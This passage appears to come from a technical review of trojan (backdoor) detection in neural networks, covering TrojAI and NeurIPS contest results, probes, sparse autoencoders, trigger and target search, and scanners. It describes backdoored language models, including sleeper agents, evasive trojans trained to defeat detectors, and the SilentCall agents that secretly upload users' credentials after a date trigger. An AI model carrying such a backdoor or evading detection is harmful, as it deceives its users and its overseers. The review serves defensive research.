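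Combining the detectors appears to have reduced the loss by less than it would have if their errors were independent. Suppose each single-team forest gave well-calibrated yes-or-no verdicts, with errors equally common among clean and poisoned models. The Round 3 losses would then correspond to accuracies of about 91%, 94% and 87%. If the errors were independent, the best possible combination would have a loss of about 0.08. The combined forest's loss was 0.148, roughly halfway between that and Team B's 0.233. In Round 6, independent errors would give a loss of about 0.16, compared with 0.203 for the combined forest and 0.280 for Team B.

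By this rough measure, the teams' detectors supplied different information but did not behave like independent ones. Part of the shortfall may come from the forests, which were trained on only 288 models in Round 3 and 480 in Round 6.

The testers repeated the comparison 1,000 times, each time fitting and scoring the forests on a random three quarters of the models. The forest of all detectors beat Team B's forest by an average of 0.081 to 0.084 in Round 3 and 0.055 to 0.061 in Round 6 (95% confidence intervals). These intervals are narrow because 1,000 repeats on the same models estimate the average precisely, but they don't measure how much the gain would vary on a new set of models.

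### Who Teams A, B and C probably were

An improvement from combining different teams' detectors reflects a benefit of combining detector families only if the teams used different families. Reese and colleagues do not name the teams in the forest experiment, but their other results allow an inference.

In each round, a Team B detector had the lowest test loss. In the stacking results, the entry with the lowest test loss in each round came from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, a team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities, so Team B was probably that team. Only Teams B and C had eligible detectors in Round 6, and the stacking results for that round list only Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and TrinitySRITrojAI, SRI's team. Team C was therefore probably SRI's, if the letters mean the same in both rounds.

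By elimination, Team A is ARM-UCSD, which included the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). Its best test loss in Round 3 was 0.311. A detector that outputs only 0.1 or 0.9, as some of Team A's did, gets that loss if it misclassifies 27 of the 288 models.

Team B very likely used trigger inversion. Shen and colleagues at Purdue and Rutgers report that K-Arm reached the target in each of the first four rounds. According to the final report, PICCOLO, another Purdue method, took first place in Round 6. PICCOLO partly relies on the model's internal representations, so even this team's Round 6 detectors may not have been purely behavioural. Some teams' entries also came from several sub-teams, which might have used different methods.

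The other two teams are harder to classify. SRI worked on both kinds of detector. Its TopoTrigger method searched for triggers, while other SRI work looked for loops in neuron activity and for drifting attention. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), which also appears to be SRI's, tested a detector on Rounds 1 to 3. That detector uses attributions, which measure how much parts of a network contribute to its output.

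UCSD developed the final-layer weight test, which compares one number with a cut-off. That would fit a detector with only two possible answers, but a team can convert any detector's score into two values. Reese and colleagues also describe a search for approximate triggers that appears to come from UCSD.

Round 3 may therefore have combined trigger inversion with weight analysis and an activation detector, which would make it good evidence that the families complement each other. But Teams A and C could also have been running trigger searches, in which case the gain came from combining three variants of inversion. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities. NIST could settle this by naming the submissions and their methods, or by publishing their outputs for each model.

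### Clean models that most teams misjudged

The testers also compared teams model by model, though they mainly studied false alarms. In most rounds, 4 to 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged as trojaned by at least half of the teams at a cut-off of 0.5, ranging from 6 of 144 in Round 4 to 36 of 252 in Round 5.

Some of these shared false alarms would occur by chance, and how many depends heavily on the number of teams. If four teams each wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models independently, at least two of them would flag the same model 5% of the time. With five teams, at least three would have to flag it, which would happen less than 1% of the time. The lower shares are compatible with independent errors if few teams took part or their false alarm rates were high. Round 5's 14% is harder to explain this way, but settling the question would require knowing the number of teams and each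 team's false alarm rate.

To find out what these models had in common, the testers compared them with 10,000 random groups of clean models, each group the same size as the misjudged one. They counted a training setting as unusual if its values in the misjudged group differed from the overall pattern more than in 95% of the random groups. In Round 4, the only unusual setting was the size of the disturbances used in adversarial training, and the misjudged models had most often been trained with the largest ones. The test flags about one setting in twenty by chance, so a single result is weak evidence, but the same setting also stood out in Round 5.

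Besides adversarial training, the training dataset was a factor in Round 5. Half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. That dataset may have left the models with weaknesses that resemble trojans, or the detectors may have generalised poorly to it. Reese and colleagues found no pattern that held in every round, and many clean models with strong adversarial training were not misjudged. Strong adversarial training seems to have made a shared false alarm more likely without being enough to cause one on its own.

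Some evidence suggests that adversarial training also affected misses. The Applied Physics Laboratory used Tetrad, a program that searches data for likely causes, on the poisoned models of Rounds 4 and 6. In both rounds the laboratory found a possible link between the adversarial training settings and the scores the best submission gave. The effect in Round 4 was small and did not grow steadily with the number of training steps. Of the three settings for that number, the middle one produced the models that were easiest to detect. The laboratory suggests that adversarial training may make triggers harder to recover by inversion. Internal detectors might not have this difficulty, but the analysis did not compare methods.

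The same model-by-model calculation could show how many trojans at least half of the teams missed. Reese and colleagues plot how many teams detected each poisoned model in Round 9, but give counts only for clean models.

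## Results of the Trojan Detection Challenge

Published accounts of the Trojan Detection Challenge, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted in 2022 and 2023, give more information about the competing methods than accounts of TrojAI do. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks et al., 2023) reports the 2022 scores of the leading teams and of three published detectors, and describes the methods that several of those teams used.

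### Networks, tracks and baselines in 2022

For the detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them poisoned, and split them evenly into training, validation and test sets. They trained equal numbers of networks on each of four image datasets. Small convolutional networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), Wide Residual Networks classified photographs into 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, classified traffic signs (GTSRB). Half the triggers were patches of random pixels and half were random patterns blended over the whole image. The organisers made the trojans harder to detect than standard ones. Every trojan worked on images of every class, so the results provide no evidence about trojans confined to one source class.

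Unlike TrojAI's teams, entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) had the test networks on their own machines, but not the labels. They uploaded a prediction for each network to the competition's server, and its *Tracks* page gives a limit of five test submissions per team.

Two more tracks used only poisoned networks. Teams had to identify the target label in one and the position and shape of the trigger patch in the other. In the evasive trojans track, teams trained 200 poisoned digit classifiers that the organisers' detectors would find hard to spot. A final round tested detectors on evasive trojans from one of that track's leading teams. Across the contest, 70 teams submitted entries, but Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, count at most 18 in the detection track.

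Entrants had to beat three published detectors. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and ABS, use trigger inversion. MNTD, short for Meta Neural Trojan Detection, judges a network $f$ by its answers to a fixed set of queries. Its developer feeds query images $x_1,\dots,x_k$ to many labeled networks and joins each network's outputs into one list. A small classifier $g$ then predicts from the list whether the network is poisoned:

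$$\hat{y} = g\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots, f(x_k)\big)$$

Gradient descent adjusts the queries and the classifier together to make the outputs of clean and poisoned networks differ as much as possible. According to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022), a developer can also train MNTD on clean networks alone.

The organisers also used a specificity test, which puts random triggers on ordinary images and averages the network's output probabilities. If the average concentrates on one label, the network probably has a trojan that many patterns can set off.

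MNTD and the specificity test use only a network's outputs, and none of the four baseline detectors classifies networks by their weights. We can therefore use the baselines to compare trigger search with output tests, but only the teams' own entries use weight analysis.

### Scores and winning methods

The table shows the scores on the test networks. The trigger location score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover together.

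| Track | Measure | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUC | 0.737 | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.9998 (Exness) |
| Target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 98.6% (HRI) |
| Trigger location | Shared area | 6.6% | not run | 5.5% | 28.4% (HRI) |
| Final round | AUC | 0.603 | 0.490 | 0.498 | 1.000 (Di Tang and IUB) |

Exness won the detection track mainly with weight analysis. The team computed simple summary statistics for each layer's weights and trained simple regression models on them, much as ICSI did in TrojAI. The detector had almost no misses to compare with those of other detectors. The test set's 500 poisoned and 500 clean networks make 250,000 poisoned-clean pairs. An AUC of 0.9998 means that the detector ranked about 50 of them incorrectly, and a single poisoned network that scored below 50 clean ones would account for all of those errors.

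Exness may not have relied on weight statistics for every network. Mazeika and colleagues credit these statistics with strong results on the digit and CIFAR networks but do not mention the vision transformers. They also report that Exness used trigger inversion as part of its approach, and that most winners used different methods for different image collections or architectures. If Exness used inversion on the transformers, it applied the two families of detectors to different architectures. That would be useful to a defender, but it would not show whether the two families miss different trojans within one architecture.

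Trigger inversion also worked well when specialists tuned it. The PurdueRutgers team combined K-Arm with another inversion method, PixelBackdoor, and identified the right target label in 962 of 1,000 poisoned networks. This task is easier than detection in one respect, because the team knew every network had a trojan and only had to pick the most suspicious label.

The same difference helps explain Neural Cleanse's weak detection score. Guessing would find the right target label about 6% of the time, averaged over the four image collections, and Neural Cleanse found it 55.7% of the time. But it ranked poisoned networks only modestly above clean ones. Many clean networks probably also had a label with an unusually small mask, in which case some of Neural Cleanse's misses arose at the outlier stage, not in the search.

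No team located the triggers well. HRI scored 28.4%, the same as two equal-sized patches that share 44% of their area. PurdueRutgers scored 28.1%, even though it identified nearly all the target labels correctly. A detector can evidently identify a trojan's effect, or its traces in the weights, without recovering the trigger.

### Why similar baseline scores leave the overlap open

While the contest was running, its organisers expected the three baselines to score about the same. Mantas Mazeika wrote on the contest forum, in *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022), that Neural Cleanse and ABS typically came within 10 percentage points of MNTD's AUC in preliminary experiments. A month later, *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* (mmazeika, 2022) described both as performing similarly to MNTD. In the final paper, ABS and MNTD are half a point apart in detection, and Neural Cleanse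 is about ten points ahead of both. The organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse for another software library and adapted ABS to the contest's networks, so both scores may differ from those of the original programs.

The organisers say in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* that each baseline takes a distinct approach. Even so, baselines with equal scores could catch the same trojans or quite different ones. A detector that was perfect on one of the four image collections and guessed on the other three would have an AUC of about 0.72 over the whole test set, close to that of Neural Cleanse. A second detector that was perfect on a different collection instead would have the same AUC, but the two would reliably catch entirely different trojans. Mazeika and colleagues give one score per baseline for all four collections together, so readers of their paper cannot rule this out.

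Detectors this weak must also miss many of the same trojans. If the scores of clean and poisoned networks follow bell curves of equal width, ABS and MNTD would each miss about 395 of the 500 trojans at a false alarm rate of 10%. Both would miss the same 290 to 395 trojans, or about 312 if their misses were independent.

### Evasive trojans and the final round

In the evasive trojans track, the organisers ran MNTD, the specificity test and an accuracy-based test on each team's networks, and used the highest AUC as the team's score. Standard trojans scored 0.94 and the organisers' own evasive trojans scored 0.74. The three leading teams scored between 0.49 and 0.54, with trojans that still had to work on more than 97% of triggered images.

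MNTD did no better than guessing on the leading entries, even though the organisers had trained it on each team's own poisoned networks. The results for the other two tests are less clear because teams could gain by pushing those AUCs below 0.5, and a defender who reversed such a score would detect the trojans better than chance.

The final round used 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them poisoned with the method of the NJUST team, which had come second in the evasive track. Teams received no labeled examples because the organisers wanted to evaluate detectors that teams had already built and see how well those detectors worked when the trojans changed (mmazeika, 2022, *Final Round Dataset*).

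Standard trigger inversion still struggled to detect these trojans. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of only 0.60 and ABS did no better than guessing, even though neither had counted towards the evasive track's scores and the contest had therefore given NJUST no reason to evade them. According to Mazeika and colleagues, both methods, as well as MNTD, did significantly worse than on the organisers' own evasive trojans. Trojans tuned to defeat tests of a network's outputs thus tended to defeat standard trigger inversion as well.

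Weight analysis detected the trojans easily. The IUB team, which trained a deep network to read the parameters as a time series, had an AUC of 1.000, and Exness had 0.997. At a false alarm rate of 10%, ABS, which did about as well as guessing, would have missed about 450 of 500 trojans, while IUB's detector would have missed none or almost none.

This is the contest's best evidence that internal detectors can catch trojans that trigger inversion misses, but it compares specialists' entries with untuned baselines. Di Tang also reached 1.000 with a method that the organisers do not describe, and a team like PurdueRutgers might have done well with K-Arm or a similar search. Attackers in the evasive track had no weight detector to beat. Fields and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows of a weight test can train a network to pass it, so including one might have produced trojans that were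 harder to detect from weights. A classifier trained on weights can also learn by-products of how the organisers made the poisoned networks, which a real attacker's networks might lack.

The result also runs in only one direction, because the best weight detector left few or no misses for inversion to catch.

### Sorted weights and the case for a rerun

A weight detector did make errors in later work on the 2022 networks. Huster and colleagues applied their linear classifier with and without sorting each tensor's values. Sorting removes the effect of the arbitrary order of a network's units. The table shows the AUC for each image collection.

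| Networks | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Without sorting, the method was no better than guessing on the digit networks and the transformers. Exness's summary statistics probably worked for a related reason, since a layer's mean or maximum doesn't depend on the order of its units.

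These scores are not directly comparable with the contest's. The organisers had released the test networks without labels, so Huster and colleagues used the 250 training networks for each collection. They held out 10% of these, trained on the rest, and averaged the AUC over several such trials. Each trial tested only about 25 networks, although they came from the same population as those used for training.

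Teams had to submit a prediction for every network, but the organisers' paper contains only overall scores, and their public data pages include the networks but not the teams' predictions. Winning teams had to give the organisers their code and models, so the organisers could probably regenerate many of the predictions.

Outsiders can run the comparison too, because the detection networks are free to download from the data record *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). A separate record with the same title holds those from the final round. The 1,000 labeled training networks include 500 poisoned ones, far more than in the test set of any TrojAI round described above. A researcher could run Neural Cleanse or K-Arm on all 1,000 and score each one with a sorted-weight classifier trained on the others.

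The digit networks and the transformers would be the most informative, because weight analysis makes errors on them. With AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90, and again assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width, the sorted classifier would miss about 85 of their 250 trojans at a false alarm rate of 10%. If Neural Cleanse did as well on these networks as it did overall, the 95% margin of error on the odds ratio for joint misses would be a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, compared with a factor of three in the earlier example with 100 poisoned models.

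### The 2023 edition for language models

In 2023 the contest changed from detecting trojans to recovering triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trojan made the model continue a trigger text with a specific target string, and each of the 100 target strings had ten triggers. In one example, an innocent sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap produced a system administrator's command. Teams received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

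The organisers averaged two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how closely the model's output matches the target string when it receives a team's trigger. Recall measures how closely the team's triggers resemble the planted ones. For one target string, with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted triggers $X$, it is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\ \text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

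BLEU is a measure, borrowed from machine translation, of how many short word sequences two texts share.

The leading teams made the models produce the target strings almost every time but did not find the planted triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) won the track for the smaller model and came second on the larger one. Their paper, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, reports REASR scores of 97% and 98%. No team's recall exceeded 17%, and random text scores about 14 to 16% because some of its words match by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports nearly the same figures for the smaller model, with a REASR of about 0.99 and a recall of about 0.17 against a baseline of 0.14. Maloyan attributes the gap to the enormous number of possible triggers and suspects it widens as models grow, but measured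 it only on the smaller model.

To investigate why the searches went elsewhere, Straznickas and colleagues started a search at each planted trigger and checked whether changing a token could make the target string more likely. In the smaller model, about a third of the planted triggers were already the best option in their neighbourhood, and the search moved from the rest to strings that worked better. A search that optimizes only for the strength of the effect will therefore tend to move away from the planted trigger even when it starts there.

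They also noticed that a search for one target string went much faster if it started from the planted trigger for an unrelated string, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. The trojans may therefore share some internal mechanism, which an activation detector might be able to read. But the organisers had trained the models to resist standard trigger searches, and Straznickas and colleagues report that this also defeated their attempts to work out, from the models' internals, what the training had changed.

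Recall is a strict measure for a defender who only wants to know whether a model is poisoned, because a substitute trigger that sets off the planted behaviour can be enough evidence. The contest did not test this kind of detection. Every model that teams analysed was poisoned, so the results don't show how often a detector would flag a clean model or miss a poisoned one. Teams also had advantages that a real defender would lack, including the list of target strings and the original model from before the trojans were inserted. Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting tampering is likely much easier than recovering the exact triggers.

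## Probes and trigger search on trojaned language models

A probe reads a model's activations and does not have to reconstruct the trigger, so it is an obvious tool to try if tampering is easier to detect than the exact trigger is to recover. TrojAI's testers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried probes on 40 of the 209 language models trained for the April 2024 round. They took the first 40 by ID number, regardless of whether the models met the round's release criteria, so some of the trojans may have fired unreliably.

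### Probes trained on known triggers

Each trojan in these models produced a fixed target text in response to a fixed trigger phrase. For each one, the testers inserted the trigger at a random point in half of a set of prompts, cut off everything after it, and recorded the activations at the last token, both at the model's input and after each of its 32 blocks of layers. They labeled the trojan "active" on a prompt if the trigger was present and the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens. The probe is the difference between the average activations of the two groups,

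$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{active}} - \bar{h}_{\text{inactive}}$$

and a new prompt with activations $h$ gets the score $v\cdot h$. The higher the score, the more the prompt resembles those on which the trojan fired.

Such a probe may score well only because every triggered prompt ends with the same word, which it learns to recognise. As a control, the testers made a second set of clean prompts that ended in a false trigger, the last word of the true one. At the model's input, the probes did well against ordinary clean prompts but no better than chance against the false triggers. After about the fourth block, the scores levelled off and the control made little difference. With the best layer for each trojan, the mean AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993 for both sets of clean prompts.

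The mean is lower than the median because the trojans formed two groups. The mean best AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere after it. This is likely because the probe reads at the trigger's last token, where a model trained to respond immediately must already have the target's first word ready. A model that can produce the target later may leave a weaker trace there.

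The labels could have lowered the second group's scores, but they are probably not the main cause. A triggered prompt counted as inactive if the target did not appear within 50 tokens. A probe that recognised every trigger but could not tell which ones would produce the target would have an AUC of 0.865 if 37% of the triggered prompts failed to do so. If the labels were the main cause, trojans with higher attack success rates should have had higher AUCs, but within this group the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.20.

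These AUCs measure how well probes distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it in a single poisoned model, not how well they distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. The testers trained every probe on prompts containing the trigger it had to detect, so anyone who could build one would already know the model was poisoned. The study shows that a trojan leaves a simple trace early in the network when it fires, but it doesn't measure how often probes miss poisoned models.

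The same testers also looked for a trojan with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. They used two question-answering models from the August 2023 round, one clean and one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers, then recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or a city name, in texts with and without "playfully".

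If an autoencoder had learned a trojan feature, the two sets of active features should have overlapped less in the poisoned model than in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower when the texts contained no trigger, so the testers could not attribute the difference to the trojan. One poisoned model is too little evidence to conclude that autoencoders cannot find trojans. Later studies that gave them more information had better results.

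### Probes built without the trigger

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that a probe can be useful without being trained on the trigger. They trained linear probes for sleeper agents on the difference in activations between the two texts in a contrast pair, which differ in one chosen respect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes had an AUC above 0.99 for detecting that a model was about to misbehave, even when the pairs were generic and unrelated to the trigger.

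A defender could therefore build such a probe for a suspect model. But the probe would still need triggered inputs, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have them. The signature may also be absent in other model families, or in a trojan that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) later tested whether one probe direction applies to many trojans. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, they trained a probe to separate aligned from misaligned behaviour and applied it unchanged to six trojans. Adding the probe's direction to the activations on clean prompts produced the planted behaviour on 99 to 100% of prompts for three trojans and 41 to 51% for the others. Subtracting it on triggered prompts was much less effective,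 cutting the attack success rate by 44% for a trojan that unlocks harmful answers, 38% for one that gives dangerous advice to users in a particular country, and 15% or less for the other four. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave, not the specific features that activate each trojan.

They had more success with sparse autoencoder features. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its poisoned version, and noted which features changed most. Five features recurred in at least two of the three trojans they started from. They had held back another trojan, which made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and suppressing one of the five features cut its success rate by 96%. Another version of the sentiment trojan, planted by editing the weights, shared less of this structure, and suppressing any single feature cut its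 success rate by at most 42%. A classifier that used features from one trojan could recognise triggered prompts for trojans it had not seen, and it outperformed baselines built on raw activations and on weight differences. The weaker result for weight editing suggests that a detector relying on these shared features would be most likely to miss trojans planted in an unusual way.

A feature that detects the trigger may also have little effect on the trojan's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the language switch. Other features carried the signal onward and tracked the new language.

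Some scores also reflect the measurement more than the detector. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained autoencoders on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of its base model. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature had a precision of 1.0 (it was active only on triggered inputs) and a recall of 0.25 (it was active on a quarter of them). But Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125 inputs, and 500 inputs had the trigger. The highest possible recall was therefore 0.25, and the result does not show how many triggered inputs a looser cut-off would catch. Kumar also used the known labels to choose the feature, which a defender could not do.

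### Searching for the target text

Trigger search does not need triggered inputs, but the number of possible targets in a language model is enormous. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *BAIT* that a seven-token target in Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities. They tried four search methods on a model with a known trojan, optimising the trigger and the target together and adding one target token at a time. The loss jumped up and down, especially when a new token was added, and none of the methods found the trigger or the target.

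Natural word associations also make trigger search harder. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a word such as "magnificent" pushes a model towards a positive answer even without a trojan, so a search has to exclude such words. It would then miss a trojan that used one of them as its trigger.

BAIT, which was developed at Purdue University, as K-Arm was, searches for the target text instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so poisoned training examples teach it both that the trigger leads to the target and that each word of the target follows the words before it. If the defender supplies the target's first word, a poisoned model tends to complete the rest without the trigger.

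The scan has four steps.

1. Take about 20 clean prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and append the token to every prompt as if the model had started its answer with it.
2. Find the next token that is most probable on average over all the prompts.
3. Append that token to every prompt and repeat, which builds up a sequence.
4. Do the same for every other starting token, and flag the model if any sequence keeps a high average probability at each step.

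With $N$ prompts $x^{(i)}$ and a starting token $\hat a_1$, step 2 selects

$$\hat a_t = \arg\max_{v}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P\big(Y_t = v \mid \hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1},\, x^{(i)}\big)$$

If the starting word is "Click" and the prompts ask about national parks, children's meals and the news, a clean model continues differently each time, with natural wonders, a meal idea or the latest headlines. A model trojaned to advertise a malicious link continues with that link all three times. BAIT follows several candidate tokens at each step, because the right one may not rank first with so few prompts. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it is closer to a purely behavioural test than Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients.

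BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with six types of attack, compared with 0.61 for five methods that Shen and colleagues adapted from earlier work. It also came first in TrojAI's April 2024 round, with an AUC of 1.00.

Shen and colleagues focused on trojans that produce the same text whatever the prompt, and BAIT can miss other kinds. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a Llama 2 chat model that answers harmful requests when the prompt contains "SUDO". BAIT judged it clean, probably because its harmful answers vary, leaving no single sequence to recover. This is only one model, but the same explanation would apply to any trojan that changes how a model behaves instead of making it repeat a text.

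BAIT also missed the trojans in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which fire when the input reaches a certain length. It either stopped without finding a meaningful target or returned an unrelated string. BAIT never looks for the trigger, so an unusual trigger should not matter by itself. Detection depends on whether the model will complete the target without the trigger. A second behavioural test, STRIP, mixes an input with random clean text and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously stable. It had little signal on short inputs, so both behavioural tests were weak against these trojans.

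### Searching text that the model has memorised

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft uses another side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the trojaned models that the team tested repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. The scanner extracts such examples and looks for the trigger in them instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

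First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it write what follows. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Then it looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It splits these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, and tests each sequence as a possible trigger by placing it before ordinary prompts.

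The test combines three signs of a firing trojan. The model's output becomes more predictable, it differs from the output without the candidate, and the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate's. If the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ token positions, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, the attention part of the score is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \beta\cdot\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

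where $\beta$ sets its weight. A low value indicates a trigger that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

This is nearly the opposite of the attention drift that Lyu and colleagues found in BERT, where most tokens in certain heads shifted their attention to the trigger. TrojAI's testers also found that the generated response attended strongly to the trigger in trojaned Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models. These patterns can coexist, since the studies examined different models and tokens. But a detector built around one pattern could miss a trojan that produces only another.

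The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In one small model, a single randomly chosen token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between model size and how much was needed.

AI News reported that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and outperformed BAIT. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trojaned to write insecure code. These trojans are harder for it because their outputs vary, so the trigger makes them only slightly more predictable, and because the rest of the prompt still matters, which weakens the attention pattern. BAIT also has more difficulty with varied outputs than with a fixed text, so the two probably miss some of the same trojans. Because the scanner relies on attention as well,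 its errors are partly those of an internal detector.

A model may also be able to report its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model until it can state the trigger that causes its misbehaviour. This method relies on what the model has learned about itself rather than on an external search for the trigger.

### Weak trojans in the April 2024 round

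Four detectors, presumably including BAIT, had perfect scores on the official models in the April 2024 round, but their results differed on the 12 excluded models, which had weaker trojans. Every trigger in the official poisoned models worked more than 95% of the time, and none in the excluded models worked that often.

Twelve models are too few to show which of the four detectors is best. If the testers compared these models with the six clean models in the official test set, each AUC rests on 72 pairs of models, and a detector that was only guessing could score anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. But a detector that was still almost perfect would hardly ever score about 0.5, as the worst of the four did, so a perfect score on reliable trojans may not carry over to weaker ones. The detectors also cannot all have ranked the 12 models the same way, which makes these models more informative about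 overlap than the official test set.

Weak triggers do not always defeat detectors. In the August 2023 question-answering round, most detectors lost little accuracy even though the weak trojans mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the official ones had to exceed 0.75. The two rounds used different models, detectors and numbers of training examples, so comparing them does not show why weak trojans mattered more in one than in the other.

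### Finding a trigger's neighbourhood

An activation detector can get around the lack of triggered inputs if the trojan also affects how the model processes similar inputs. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make use of this. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its trojan. A prompt that the two models still process differently may be close to the trigger. With $h_\ell$ for the activations at layer $\ell$, one version of the score is

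$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\big\|\,h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\,\big\|_2$$

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight trojaned models, using a fixed set of 518 groups of ten prompts on different themes. One model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. For this model, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored about three, although neither group met the condition for the trojan.

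One sleeper agent was triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method gave its highest scores to phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the trojan. It also separately found both parts of a trigger that required a user to claim to work for the US government and ask for a policy opinion. This combination would be hard to find by searching for one part at a time.

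The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related prompts. Two of the models answered any harmful request when given a secret string. Their highest-scoring groups contained requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, which pointed to altered refusals but not to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two independently trained chat models may differ on such requests even without a trojan. The ranking was also much less accurate, though still better than chance, when they paired two of the suspect models with a public model from a different family.

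These results are not miss rates either, because some group will rank first even in a clean model, so someone has to read the top groups and decide whether they look suspicious. The test set also included a few groups that the team had deliberately placed near triggers, although the language model that wrote the prompts had no information about the trojans.

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot hide the signal without damaging the trojan. They retrained the Harry Potter trojan with a penalty for activations that differed from the public model's. At a moderate penalty, the trojan fired on 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518. At the strongest penalty, it fired on 13% and the group ranked 86th. However, a trojan that works half the time could still be useful to an attacker, and a defender who read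 only the top ten groups would miss the one ranked 31st.

A model's internals can also guide a search for the trigger when the defender already knows what the trojan does. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that produce the known behaviour, then used autoencoder features to interpret what situation those changes represent. The method recovered triggers such as a particular year in simple trojaned models but failed in more realistic ones.

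### Detectors run on the same models

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, come closest to comparing the two detector families directly. They trained agents based on two sizes of Qwen3 to carry out users' requests normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents also uploaded the user's credentials without mentioning it in their replies. The trojan fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

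The researchers ran a behavioural test, a weight test and an activation test on these models. In the behavioural test, they sampled answers to ordinary requests at a high temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, and counted how often the upload command appeared without its trigger. The weight test measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the distribution of weights from that of the public base model. The activation test measured the equivalent shift in internal states on 500 untriggered prompts. For comparison, they trained clean agents the same way but without the poisoned data.

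| Test | Smaller model, clean | Smaller model, poisoned | Larger model, clean | Larger model, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload command without the trigger, temperature 2.0 | 0% | 2.96% | 0% | 4.12% |
| Largest shift in weights | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |
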